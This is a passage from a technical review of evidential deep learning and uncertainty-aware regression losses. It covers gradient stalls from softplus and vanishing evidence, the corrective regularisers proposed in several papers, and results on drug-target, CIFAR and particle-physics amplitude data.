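| Loss | Tied for best accuracy | Tied for best likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood | 5 | 3 |
| β-NLL, b = 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Student-t likelihood | 5 | 10 |
| Squared error | 12 | – |

The Student-t network is the closest of these to evidential regression, though it has no evidence penalty. Its likelihoods were good, but by this count it was no more accurate than the Gaussian network, so better uncertainty estimates didn't prevent the loss of accuracy.

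In another test, networks predicted how an object moves when an agent acts on it. The root mean squared error was 0.0192 with the Gaussian likelihood, 0.0064 with b = 0.5 and 0.0068 with squared error. The likelihood-trained network had in effect stopped learning from some examples and assigned them high uncertainty. Seitzer and colleagues found that these were the most important examples in the dataset, the ones with non-trivial interactions between objects. A monitor would probably flag them, but better training would have made many of the flags unnecessary.

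Giving uncertain examples less weight is useful when the targets really are noisy, so Seitzer and colleagues don't claim that one loss suits every task. Recent papers still use their fix. *Patch2Loc* (2025), a method for finding brain lesions, uses b = 0.5 because likelihood training can settle on poor solutions, and *Halo* (2026) uses it to fit the mean and variance of forecasts. *CAAL* (2026), which predicts atmospheric quantities, includes b = 0.5 and b = 1 among its baselines.

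In *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) go further for datasets in which some target values are rare, such as photographs of very old people in age estimation. They multiply the squared error by a weight that grows with σ and with the rarity of the target, so that uncertain examples have more influence on training, not less. A separate loss trains σ without affecting the mean. They report the best results for rare targets on three datasets by two of their measures. Their method also changes the network's internal features, so the weighting may not explain all of the gain. The weighting could also make a network fit noise, since a large σ may come from targets that no model could predict.

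### An added loss with a cap

Oh and Shin fix the evidential network by adding a second loss for the prediction alone. The simplest choice is squared error, whose gradient doesn't depend on ν. Training one network on several losses is called multi-task learning.

Both losses always move γ towards the target, but they can still conflict because γ, ν, α and β all depend on the same hidden layers. Changing a shared weight to improve γ may also change ν. If the likelihood loss is lowering ν at that moment, the two losses may push the weight in opposite directions.

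Oh and Shin conjecture that this conflict is worst when the likelihood is raising the network's uncertainty. They derive two thresholds for the squared error d². Above the first, the likelihood lowers ν, and above the second it lowers α:

U_ν = β(1 + ν)/(αν)

U_α = [2β(1 + ν)/ν] × [exp(ψ(α + ½) − ψ(α)) − 1].

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ. U_ν equals the squared predictive width, so the likelihood lowers ν whenever the error is larger than the width. In the crossing example, the thresholds on the squared error are 3.33 and 3.95, so an error above 1.8 minutes lowers ν, and an error above 2.0 minutes also lowers α.

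The capped loss follows the squared error up to a threshold U and continues as a straight line:

- d², if d² is below U
- 2√U |d| − U, otherwise.

Oh and Shin call the capped loss a Lipschitz loss, after the term for a function whose slope stays within a fixed bound. With U = 3.33, the gradient for a 5-minute error is 3.65 instead of 10. U is the smallest threshold in the current batch, so the most confident example usually determines the cap for all the others. An example with ν = 0.01 and β = 8 in that batch would also have a gradient of 3.65, about 170 times its gradient from the likelihood loss. The full method, MT-ENet, minimises the sum of the marginal likelihood loss, the capped loss and the weighted evidence penalty.

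To check the conjecture, they measured the angle between the gradients of the likelihood and the added loss during training. The two gradients were much more closely aligned with the cap than with plain squared error. Weighting the squared error by 0.1 did not solve the problem, as expected, since a smaller weight shortens a gradient without changing its direction. The cap changes the direction by reducing the influence of the examples with the largest errors.

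The added loss treats ν, α and β as constants, so it does not resolve the ambiguity that Meinert and colleagues found in those outputs.

### From a sparse curve to drug-target pairs

The synthetic test is a wavy curve with 900 training points on the left and 20 on the right. Oh and Shin compared their own evidential network with four other methods: the original evidential network, a five-model ensemble, dropout, and a Gaussian process (a statistical model that fits smooth functions). Only the original evidential network failed to fit the sparse region, although its uncertainty there was well calibrated. They judged this from plots and gave no error figures.

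For the nine tabular datasets from *Deep Evidential Regression*, the older methods' scores came from earlier papers, and only the new method was run. Its average error was lower than the published evidential score on six datasets, equal on one and higher on two. Most of the differences are small. The error fell clearly on the power plant data, from 4.23 to 4.03. It also fell from 1.57 to 1.03 on yachts, but the earlier figure was very uncertain. Dropout had a lower error than the new method on six of the nine datasets. The likelihood improved over the published evidential scores on seven, but the networks come from different studies, so differences in tuning or code could account for some of this.

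The drug-target experiments are more informative because Oh and Shin trained every network themselves. They used DeepDTA, an existing network that takes a molecule's chemical formula as a string of characters and a protein as a sequence of amino acids. The Davis dataset has 30,056 measured pairs of 68 compounds and 442 proteins, and the Kiba dataset has 118,254 pairs of 2,111 compounds and 229 proteins. All the proteins in both are kinases, a family of enzymes. They drew the third dataset from the BindingDB database and left out kinases. Lower is better for every measure in the table.

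| Dataset and measure | Evidential | With capped loss | With plain squared error | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, mean squared error | 0.275 | 0.273 | 0.266 | 0.248 |
| Davis, negative log likelihood | −2.34 | −2.42 | −2.43 | 0.63 |
| Davis, calibration error | 0.184 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.217 |
| Kiba, mean squared error | 0.190 | 0.181 | 0.176 | 0.178 |
| Kiba, negative log likelihood | −1.54 | −1.43 | −1.28 | 0.47 |
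| Kiba, calibration error | 0.077 | 0.066 | 0.081 | 0.162 |
| BindingDB, mean squared error | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| BindingDB, negative log likelihood | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.90 |
| BindingDB, calibration error | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.134 |

Plain squared error reduced the evidential network's error by 3% on Davis, 7% on Kiba and 10% on BindingDB. We would expect this if the likelihood had been giving some pairs very small gradients, though Oh and Shin don't report how large the gradients or predictive widths were on these data. The capped loss reduced the error by only 1%, 5% and 1%. The cap therefore loses most of the gain in accuracy but improves calibration, though the likelihood still got somewhat worse on Kiba.

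Dropout was more accurate than the capped version on all three datasets, but its calibration was the worst. Oh and Shin think dropout did well on Davis because it copes with noisy labels. The original study recorded every affinity below 5 as 5, which may make many of the Davis targets wrong.

They also tested whether the epistemic score could detect unfamiliar pairs. They trained the networks on BindingDB without kinases, then paired kinases with detergent molecules to create out-of-distribution inputs. The original and capped networks separated these from ordinary test pairs well, and the capped version had the higher AUROC. The network with plain squared error did considerably worse despite having the most accurate predictions, so choosing by prediction error alone would select the network that is worst at detecting unfamiliar pairs. The test is fairly easy, however, because neither the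 proteins nor the molecules were of a kind seen in training.

The aleatoric score did not rise on the unfamiliar pairs in any of the three evidential networks, and its AUROC was below 0.5. This shows that the two scores respond differently to unfamiliar pairs, and Oh and Shin take it as evidence that the networks separate the two kinds of uncertainty. But the test doesn't show whether the epistemic score stays low on noisy pairs that the network has learned well, which was the NeurIPS reviewer's concern.

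### How long training takes

These comparisons don't measure how fast the networks learn, because Oh and Shin report accuracy only at the end of training, after 40 epochs on the tabular data, 200 on Davis and Kiba, and 100 on BindingDB. The original evidential network might have caught up with more training, or it might have been stuck and needed a different loss. On the sine curve, the Gaussian network still fit poorly after a hundred times as many updates.

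Users of the original evidential code have reported other problems. A May 2024 copy of its GitHub *Issues* page lists three open reports. One user asks whether it is normal for the loss to become negative. It is, because a narrow distribution can have a density above 1, which makes the negative logarithm less than zero. Another user finds the epistemic uncertainty on the toy dataset "weird", and the third reports a programming error in the classification loss. None mentions slow training, but three reports are a very small sample, and a user whose network had stalled might not have recognised the cause.

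More recent evidence from Gaussian heads suggests that long training often solves the problem. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, compared several losses on different kinds of data and trained every network until its mean prediction stopped improving. They generally did not see the optimisation problem that Seitzer and colleagues had described. On four energy properties of the QM9 molecules, the plain Gaussian likelihood gave errors 4 to 7% higher than a network with a single shared variance, which learns its mean as if from squared error. On most of the other QM9 properties they list, the Gaussian likelihood was at least as accurate. These large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, whereas the networks on the sine curve could not fit the whole curve for a long time.

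With long training, the predicted variances approached zero along with the errors on the training data, and the networks became far too confident on new data. Jordahn and colleagues had to rescale the variances using examples kept out of training. They then propose training an ordinary network for the prediction, freezing it, and fitting a small variance output to its internal features on held-out data, so that the variance has no effect on the prediction. On QM9, this matched the accuracy of the shared-variance network and had the best likelihood on most of the properties. The method needs only one run of the network per prediction, but its variance measures total error without separating data noise from model uncertainty.

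## Training examples from which the network stops learning

When the predictive distribution is wide, γ moves only slowly towards the target. The outputs that carry the evidence, ν, α and β, can also stall, but for a different reason. They have to be positive, so the network passes each raw output through a function such as softplus, which is almost flat where its value is close to zero. A training example whose raw outputs fall on the flat part produces almost no correction to the weights, even when the uncertainty is far too high given its label. Researchers described this effect first in classification and then in regression, often in the stronger terms that the network "cannot learn" from such examples.

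### The flat end of softplus

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, define the high-uncertainty area as the region where α is close to 1. The aleatoric and epistemic formulas both divide by α − 1, so both uncertainties are very large there. The network computes α from a raw output o as

α = log(1 + exp(o)) + 1,

so α approaches 1 as o becomes very negative. To correct o, the optimiser needs the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

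∂L_NLL/∂o = ∂L_NLL/∂α × ∂α/∂o.

With d = γ − y for the error and ψ for the digamma function, the marginal likelihood loss gives

∂L_NLL/∂α = log(1 + νd²/(2β(1 + ν))) + ψ(α) − ψ(α + ½).

At α = 1 the digamma terms sum to −0.61, and the logarithm grows only slowly with the error, so this factor stays moderate. The other factor is the slope of softplus, 1/(1 + exp(−o)). It is 0.5 at o = 0, 0.0067 at o = −5 and 0.000045 at o = −10. The table shows the effect in the railway crossing example, with ν = 4, β = 8 and a prediction that is 1 minute off.

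| o | α | Slope | Epistemic variance | Gradient on o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | 3 | 0.86 | 1 | −0.11 |
| 0 | 1.69 | 0.5 | 2.9 | −0.14 |
| −5 | 1.0067 | 0.0067 | 298 | −0.0037 |
| −10 | 1.000045 | 0.000045 | 44,000 | −0.000026 |

The gradient is negative in every row, so training would raise α and lower the uncertainty. But the gradient is over 4,000 times smaller in the bottom row than in the top row, even though the network's prediction there is within a minute of the actual delay and its epistemic standard deviation is about 210 minutes. If o were a free parameter and everything else stayed fixed, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 would need nearly 4 million steps to raise it from −10 to −5. The evidence penalty doesn't help, because its gradient contains the same slope and would push α lower.

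With softplus, only α gets stuck in this way. Ye and colleagues write that ν and β behave similarly, but they analyse only α. The slope vanishes for all three, but for ν and β the derivative of the loss with respect to the output grows as fast as the slope shrinks. When ν is tiny, the term −1/(2ν) dominates ∂L_NLL/∂ν and the slope is approximately ν, so their product tends to −½. For β the product tends to −α, unless the prediction is exact. The likelihood therefore still pushes a tiny ν or β back up if the other outputs stay fixed.

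### A regulariser that cancels the slope

To restore the missing gradient, Ye and colleagues add a term to the loss, with a weight λ₁:

L_U = −|y − γ| log(exp(α − 1) − 1).

Since α − 1 = log(1 + exp(o)), the expression inside the logarithm equals exp(o), and the whole term is −|y − γ| · o. Its gradient with respect to o is −|y − γ|, without the softplus slope as a factor. With λ₁ = 0.01, raising o from −10 to −5 in the crossing example would take about 50,000 steps instead of nearly 4 million.

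L_U's push on α doesn't fade as α grows, and it is strongest where the prediction is worst. L_U therefore adds evidence for wrong predictions while the evidence penalty removes it. The slope of softplus is always below 1, so if λ₁ is larger than λ, L_U outweighs the penalty on α everywhere. L_U also depends on γ, and once o is positive, a larger error lowers L_U. Minimising it then favours larger errors unless the code treats |y − γ| as a constant. Ye and colleagues report that setting λ₁ too low or too high makes L_U infinite and ruins the uncertainty estimates, but that results were stable over a range in between.

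They tested the regulariser by starting networks inside the high-uncertainty area on purpose, using a large negative bias in the layer that computes the evidence. On the cubic curve, the original loss left the uncertainty high across the whole range, while the regularised network's uncertainty band roughly matched its errors. They judged this from plots. For depth estimation from photographs they also give calibration errors:

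| Start of training | Original loss | Likelihood only, no penalty | With uncertainty regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the high-uncertainty area | 0.226 | 0.225 | 0.024 |
| Ordinary start | 0.137 | 0.198 | 0.029 |

The regulariser clearly enables a network that starts in the area to learn, but its benefit after an ordinary start is less certain. Amini and colleagues reported a calibration error of 0.033 for the original loss on this task. Ye and colleagues followed the same set-up, but their run of the original loss gave an error about four times as large. The regulariser's result is only a small improvement on the 0.033 that Amini and colleagues reported.

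The results on the nine tabular datasets raise a similar doubt. The regularised network's average error was 3.02 on the power plant data and 3.70 on the protein data, compared with 4.23 and 4.64 for the original evidential network. But Ye and colleagues also trained a network on the marginal likelihood alone, without the penalty or the regulariser, and its errors were 3.01 and 3.71. Its negative log likelihood was also within 0.03 of the regularised network's on all nine datasets. The figures for the original network match those in *Deep Evidential Regression*. Most of the gain must therefore come from dropping the penalty or from differences in code or tuning.

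### Evidence contraction

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *The Evidence Contraction Issue in Deep Evidential Regression*, start from the same positivity constraint but focus on the prediction rather than the uncertainty. They call a fall in ν and α during training "evidence contraction", and attribute most of the harm to the fall in ν, because the gradient on γ shrinks with ν. In the crossing example with a 5-minute error, lowering α from 3 to 1 cuts the gradient on γ from 0.78 to 0.33, while lowering ν from 4 to 0.01 cuts it to 0.02. A network stuck at α ≈ 1 can therefore still learn to predict well, even though its uncertainty estimates are enormous, but a network with a tiny ν may stop improving its predictions.

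They expect contraction on hard examples, where large errors drive ν down, and argue that ν then stays near zero because the slope of softplus vanishes. But their formula for ∂L_NLL/∂ν contains a −1/(2ν) term that cancels this slope, so that step of the argument fails for both softplus and the exponential function. The slow learning of γ doesn't depend on that step.

Their remedy adds the squared error divided by the total variance:

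(y − γ)² · ν(α − 1) / (β(1 + ν)).

Wu and colleagues hold the variance constant during differentiation, so the term trains only γ, not the evidence. Its multiplier shrinks with ν, so the term does not provide the lower bound that they say keeps the gradient on γ from falling to zero. In the crossing example, the multiplier falls from 0.2 at ν = 4 to 0.0025 at ν = 0.01, which reduces the added gradient for a 5-minute error from 2.0 to 0.025. The smaller value still roughly doubles the tiny likelihood gradient. The gradient printed in their proof is for the absolute error rather than the squared error, and it would be ten times smaller than the 0.025 above.

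The measured gains are modest. Mean squared error fell from 0.28 to 0.26 on the Davis drug-target data and from 0.19 to 0.18 on Kiba. On SST-5, a set of sentences rated for sentiment, it fell from 0.54 to 0.52, but the calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.11. The improvement on the power plant data looks much larger, from the published 4.23 to 3.02. But Ye and colleagues also got 3.02 with a different regulariser and 3.01 with none, so neither remedy is likely to explain the improvement. The papers share a co-author, Hua Wei, and may have used the same set-up.

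### How a photograph ends up with no evidence

In classification, the loss itself can lead an example to the flat region. For an image whose label yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, Sensoy and colleagues minimise

Σₖ [(yₖ − αₖ/S)² + αₖ(S − αₖ)/(S²(S + 1))].

The first term is the squared error, and the second is the Dirichlet variance. The KL penalty on wrong evidence is computed with the correct class's α set to 1, so it does not penalize evidence for that class.

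Suppose the traffic camera photographs a bus. With 27 units of evidence for "car" and none for the other classes, the loss is 1.81. It drops to 0.83 if all the evidence disappears and to 0.01 if the network outputs 27 units for "bus" instead. Removing the wrong evidence also brings the KL penalty down to zero. The network must then build up evidence for "bus", but the gradient on each raw output again includes the slope of the function that keeps evidence positive as a factor.

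*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) calls this the zero-evidence region and proves that the gradient vanishes there. The proof also covers two other losses from the same family: the marginal likelihood loss log S − log α_c, where c is the correct class, and the expected cross-entropy ψ(S) − ψ(α_c). The KL penalty has no gradient on the correct class, so it can't move an image out of the region. An ordinary softmax classifier doesn't have this problem. If its three probabilities are equal, the gradient on the correct class is −0.67, however negative the raw outputs are.

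In their smallest demonstration, they trained a small image network on four handwritten digits, using ReLU, the function max(0, o), and Sensoy and colleagues' loss without the penalty. Accuracy on the four images rose to 50% within a few iterations and stayed there through iteration 100, because the evidence for the two misclassified images had fallen to zero. A softmax version of the network soon classified all four correctly.

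### ReLU, softplus and the exponential

The choice of function determines how flat the region is:

| Raw output o | ReLU slope | Softplus slope | Exponential slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 148 |

ReLU has zero slope for every negative output. Pandey and Yu prove that the exponential gives larger updates than softplus when all raw outputs are negative, and they recommend the exponential. But its slope is 1 + exp(o) times that of softplus, where o is the raw output. This factor is at most 2 for negative outputs and less than 1.01 at o = −5, so the exponential has practically no advantage over softplus deep in the zero-evidence region, where learning is slowest.

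The exponential has a much clearer advantage over softplus when a network has a lot of evidence for a wrong class. With the marginal likelihood loss, the gradient on a wrong class is the activation function's slope divided by S. Suppose the camera's network outputs 1,000 units of evidence for "car" on the bus photograph and none for the other classes, so S = 1,003. With softplus the gradient on "car" is about 0.001, so the mistake is hard to correct, while with the exponential it is nearly 1. The softplus gradient on a wrong class also can't exceed 1/K, which is 0.01 with 100 classes.

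Pandey and Yu compared the functions on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and its last column includes their proposed correction.

| Loss | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (Sensoy and colleagues) | 31.5 | 15.7 | 43.0 | 75.7 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 68.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
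| Marginal likelihood | 61.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The loss matters at least as much as the activation function. The squared-error loss never exceeds 2, however wrong the network is, and Pandey and Yu think this bound restricts learning. Softplus did worse than ReLU with this loss, the opposite of what we would expect from their slopes, so flatness can't be the only cause of poor accuracy. The exponential beat softplus by 1.6 percentage points with the marginal likelihood in 2023, but by only 0.15 points in the newer CIFAR-100 runs reported in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, which is less than the variation between seeds.

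### A correction weighted by vacuity

Pandey and Yu restore the gradient by rewarding evidence for the correct class. With v for the vacuity K/S and e_c for the evidence for the correct class, the added term is

L_cor = −v log e_c,

and they treat v as a constant when differentiating. With the exponential function, e_c = exp(o_c), so log e_c is simply the raw output o_c. In terms of derivatives, the logarithm contributes 1/e_c, which cancels the slope e_c and leaves a gradient of −v. At zero evidence v is 1, so the correction has its full strength exactly where the ordinary loss has none.

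For the bus photograph with all three raw outputs at −5, the marginal likelihood loss has a gradient of −0.0045 on "bus", and the correction adds −0.99 to it. If the evidence later reaches 27 units, v falls to 0.1 and the correction becomes a tenth as strong.

The regression regulariser also inverts the function with a logarithm, but this method suits classification better because the label identifies the class that should gain evidence. Increasing e_c therefore always supports the right answer. In regression, α supports whatever value the network currently predicts, and Ye and colleagues' regulariser increases α most when that value is wrong.

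*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (December 2025) writes the correction as −v · o_c and switches it off once o_c is positive, so that it doesn't add evidence to examples that already have some. The paper also introduces a function that equals exp(o) for negative o and o + 1 for positive o. This keeps the exponential's slope where evidence is near zero, but makes evidence grow only linearly for positive outputs. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the correction, averaged over three seeds, for runs using the marginal likelihood loss.

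| Task | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential for negative o, linear for positive o |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 → 95.3 | 95.2 → 95.4 | 95.2 → 95.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 → 76.1 | 75.8 → 76.0 | 75.5 → 75.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 90.3 → 90.6 | 90.0 → 90.6 | 90.2 → 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 training image per class | 38.9 → 46.6 | 37.5 → 46.5 | 36.8 → 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 training images per class | 47.9 → 74.1 | 49.1 → 77.0 | 49.4 → 76.1 |

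On the full datasets the correction adds about half a percentage point or less, but with only five training images per class it adds more than 26 points. With so few examples, the network has little else to learn from when it stops learning from some of them. The penalty on wrong evidence was also strong in these small-data runs, and a strong penalty pushes more images towards zero evidence.

Pandey and Yu trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested whether vacuity could separate ordinary test images from out-of-distribution inputs, which were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The AUROC was 0.743 for ReLU, 0.806 for softplus and 0.880 for the exponential. The correction raised the exponential network's AUROC only to 0.883. A plain softmax network, scored by its highest class probability, reached 0.867, higher than the evidential networks with ReLU or softplus.

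The correction had a larger effect in the test with five training images per class, where the AUROC rose from 0.633 to 0.882 at a medium penalty strength. However, the score in that test was 1 minus the highest predicted probability, which does not measure evidence separately. The gain shows that the better-trained network produced more useful probabilities, but we can infer little about vacuity from it.

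### Slow, stuck or merely unlucky

The claim that a network cannot learn from these examples is literally true only for ReLU. With softplus or the exponential, the gradient only approaches zero as o goes to minus infinity. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* describes this more precisely than the 2023 paper, as a "learning-freeze" in which gradients become extremely small.

Small gradients may still reduce uncertainty if training lasts long enough. Wu and colleagues tracked the total uncertainty on the Davis data during training. It dropped quickly with their added loss term, while the original loss took almost 30,000 iterations to reach the same level. By the end of training, the two losses gave comparable uncertainty.

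Other examples can also help a stalled one. All the outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so a correction from one photograph changes the raw outputs for the rest and may move a stalled one back to where the slope is larger. This was unlikely in the experiment with four digits, because only two images could provide any corrections. It is much more likely with a large dataset, but not guaranteed. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* reports an average accuracy of only 19.5% for ReLU on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10%. The standard deviation between seeds was 13.4 points, so whether a ReLU network escapes may depend on its starting weights.

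The optimiser also matters, because Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight and for the bias of the unit that outputs α. If all the examples have a tiny gradient on o, Adam enlarges the steps almost to their normal size. Ye and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.005 on the cubic curve. At that rate, if o were a free parameter, Adam could raise it from −10 to −5 in about 1,000 steps, yet their network with the original loss stayed in the high-uncertainty area. A possible reason is the size of the starting bias, which they describe only as large. By default, Adam adds 10⁻⁸ to its divisor, and at o = −20 the slope of softplus is already smaller than that, so the steps shrink again. Adam also helps less when only some examples stall, because it rescales the step for each weight rather than the gradient from each example.

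None of these four papers measured the effect of shared weights or of the optimiser separately. Pandey and Yu used Adam for handwritten digits and stochastic gradient descent for the other datasets, so the optimiser changed along with the difficulty of the task. Neither regression paper counted how many examples drift into the flat region on their own after an ordinary start. Earlier results are mixed. Training pushed the evidence towards zero in Tan and colleagues' molecular simulation networks, but Meinert and colleagues found that α settled near 2 on the cubic curve, well outside the high-uncertainty area.

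### False alarms on familiar inputs

When the network stops learning from an example, the example's epistemic score stays high even though the network trained on it. A user who sees the high score will usually conclude, wrongly, that the input is unlike the training data. Familiar but hard inputs are likely to be affected, because they had large errors early in training and so lost their evidence.

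Ye and colleagues show the problem clearly in a network that predicts two coordinates of points around a circle. The network bounds one of its evidence outputs with tanh, a function that is flat at both ends. When they initialised the network on the flat part, its uncertainty stayed unreasonably high, although it predicted the coordinates about as well as the regularised network did. A monitor that flags predictions with uncertainty above a fixed threshold would flag nearly all of them, mostly wrongly.

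Raising the threshold would fix this if every score were too high by the same factor, but not if only some examples stall, because their scores would then be similar to those of truly unfamiliar inputs. Pandey and Yu plotted the internal features of 500 CIFAR-100 training images from a ReLU network in two dimensions. The images with zero evidence were scattered among the others. Such plots can distort distances, so this one only weakly supports the idea that these images lacked evidence because of how training went rather than because they were unusual.

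Active learning would also work less well, because it might keep selecting inputs from which the network learns very little, and training on more of them would not stop the network from flagging such inputs as uncertain.

None of the four papers reports a false-alarm rate at a given threshold. The closest figures are the average vacuities from the test with house numbers. The correction lowered vacuity from 0.32 to 0.27 on ordinary test images and from 0.77 to 0.76 on the house numbers, so most of the reduction was on the ordinary images. The ranking of those images by confidence hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 98.95% to 99.35% among the most confident 20% of test predictions and fell from 96.5% to 96.2% among the most confident 50%.

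Removing the penalty on wrong evidence doesn't solve the problem. Without it, the CIFAR-100 network in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* was highly confident in all its test predictions, and its vacuity stayed low even as adversarial noise caused more errors, so vacuity would not flag many of those errors. With a strong penalty, the uncorrected network's accuracy fell to 34.3%, but its calibration error was only 1.6% because it gave nearly uniform predictions and was usually wrong. The corrected network kept an accuracy of about 70% but had a calibration error of 26.4% because it was far too unsure of its predictions. Choosing by calibration error would therefore favor the uncorrected network, although using the corrected one would still mean sending many correct predictions for review.

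Scoring the training examples is a simple way to look for the problem before a monitor goes into use. Pandey and Yu scored the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images after 200 epochs with a strong penalty. Vacuity was about 0.99 or higher on all of them with ReLU, on 59% with softplus and on 97% with the exponential, even though the exponential is supposed to have the smallest zero-evidence region. A monitor with a threshold of 0.99 would therefore have flagged almost all of the exponential network's own training images. With the correction, only 30 images had vacuity that high.

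## Fixing one output in terms of another in particle-collision calculations

An evidential regression network has four outputs, but its marginal likelihood loss determines only the three parameters of a Student-t distribution. Even after a stalled gradient is restored, this loss therefore doesn't determine how the network should divide its variance between noise and epistemic uncertainty. The most direct fix is to remove one of the outputs. Meinert and Lavin proposed this in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, and particle physicists later tried it on a problem where the right answers are known from theory.

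### One count in place of two

Meinert and Lavin also wanted to predict several targets at once. If a network predicts both the delay at a railway crossing and the length of the queue, two separate evidential heads cannot represent the fact that long delays come with long queues. Meinert and Lavin replace the unknown variance with an unknown covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each target and the covariance of each pair. This turns the normal-inverse-gamma distribution into a normal-inverse-Wishart distribution, which has one count of imagined observations for the means and another for the covariance matrix. For a single target, these counts are ν and 2α.

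They tie the counts together with a ratio r that the user chooses:

2α = rν.

The network no longer needs a separate output for ν, so it has three outputs for one target and six for two. The loss also no longer includes the evidence penalty. Each Student-t distribution corresponds to exactly one set of outputs, because its degrees of freedom give α, α fixes ν, and the width then gives β.

They give two reasons for the tie. They find it unnatural for the ratio between the two counts to fluctuate widely across the data, with, say, 100 observations behind the mean and 3 behind the variance for one input and the reverse for the next. The other reason concerns the limit of no epistemic uncertainty, where ν goes to infinity and the prediction should become a normal distribution. With w for the predictive width, the Student-t density is proportional to

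[1 + (y − γ)²/(2αw²)]^(−(α + ½)).

As α grows, this tends to the normal curve exp(−(y − γ)²/(2w²)), and w² tends to β/α. Tying α to ν makes α grow whenever ν does. Without this constraint, ν could go to infinity while α stayed at 3, and the prediction would keep the heavy tails of a Student-t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom.

Meinert and Lavin also considered using a better penalty. But a penalty computed from the Student-t distribution alone, such as its entropy or peak height, is the same for all sets of outputs that produce the same distribution, so it cannot distinguish between them.

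Fixing one output in terms of the other does not determine r. A Bayesian argument supports r = 1, since each real observation adds one to both ν and 2α. Meinert and Lavin use that value in their experiment, but they treat r as a setting and concede that the method loses the overall scale of both uncertainties. Users who need that scale have to rescale the uncertainties.

### A function with known values

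Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) compare recorded proton collisions with simulated ones. For each possible arrangement of outgoing particles, the simulation needs the squared scattering amplitude, a number that determines how likely the arrangement is. Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026) report in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* that calculating one value can take minutes or hours, while a trained network approximates it in microseconds. They add that physicists cannot use such a prediction without a reliable estimate of its error.

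*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* studies collisions in which two gluons produce two photons and another gluon. The data are 1.1 million calculated amplitudes that span about five orders of magnitude, and the team normally trained on 70% of them for 1,000 epochs. The networks receive the energies and momenta of the particles and predict the logarithm of the amplitude. Because the calculated values are practically free of noise, the team can add noise of a known size, or delete part of the data, and check whether the uncertainties respond correctly.

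The paper calls the two uncertainties "systematic" and "statistical" but computes them with Amini and colleagues' formulas for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Its systematic uncertainty includes both noise and errors from a network too limited to fit the function.

The team trained one evidential network with the evidence penalty, at λ = 0.01, and another with the tie, at r = 1. (The paper's conclusion prints the tie as α = 2ν, but its equations and plots use 2α = ν.) Both had an average relative error of about 0.003%, comparable to the errors of an ordinary network and a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its weights and samples from it. Both evidential networks' aleatoric uncertainties were well calibrated over the test set. Their epistemic uncertainties were much smaller, and slightly smaller with the tie than with the penalty.

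The team checked each uncertainty by dividing the network's error by it. These ratios, called pulls, should follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but they were spread much more widely when the divisor was the epistemic uncertainty. The data contain no noise, so all of the error comes from the network, yet the aleatoric formula accounts for most of it. The Bayesian network behaved the same way, so fixing one output in terms of another is not the cause.

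The clean data are a weak test of whether fixing one output in terms of another works better than the penalty, because the penalty has little effect late in training. Once the errors are around 10⁻⁵, a penalty with λ = 0.01 adds only about 10⁻⁷ to the loss for each unit of evidence.

The team also trained repulsive ensembles, whose loss includes a term that pushes the members' predictions apart. With up to 128 members, the average error levelled off at about 0.005%. Averaging the members' variances overstated the error, because combining the predictions improves accuracy but doesn't reduce the average variance. The team fixed this by training another network to predict the error of the combined prediction, a step the evidential network didn't need.

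Tying the two outputs together does not address slow learning, because a wide predictive distribution still shrinks the gradient on γ, but this may matter little on these data. Training with an ordinary Gaussian likelihood gave more accurate predictions than squared error on the clean amplitudes, the opposite of what Seitzer and colleagues found on their sine curve. A version of the Gaussian loss that removes the variance from the gradient on the mean was the least accurate of the three.

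### Adding noise

Calculations of amplitudes can become unstable near certain energies. To imitate this, the team added normally distributed noise to the training amplitudes where the combined mass of the outgoing particles fell in a band around 200 GeV. They used only the tied evidential network for this test because the version with the penalty gave significantly worse results. In a second test, the noise increased continuously as the combined mass approached 200 GeV.

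| Test | Tied evidential network | Repulsive ensemble | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band with 10% or 1% noise | Correct level and edges, well calibrated | Correct level and edges, calibration slightly off at 1% | Correct level and edges, well calibrated |
| Band with 0.1% noise | Blurred edges, well calibrated | Correct edges, calibration slightly off | Correct edges, well calibrated |
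| Narrower bands | Correct edges, wrong noise level | Nearly correct down to 1 GeV either side | About as good as the ensemble |
| Noise rising towards 200 GeV | Approximately correct, poor close to 200 GeV | Nearly correct, except close to 200 GeV at the lowest noise | Too high at the strongest noise, poor close to 200 GeV |

A single evidential network, run once, did nearly as well as methods that need many runs, provided the noise was strong and covered a wide enough band. In the second test, all three methods overestimated the noise within 5 GeV of the peak, and the evidential network did so most at the lowest noise setting.

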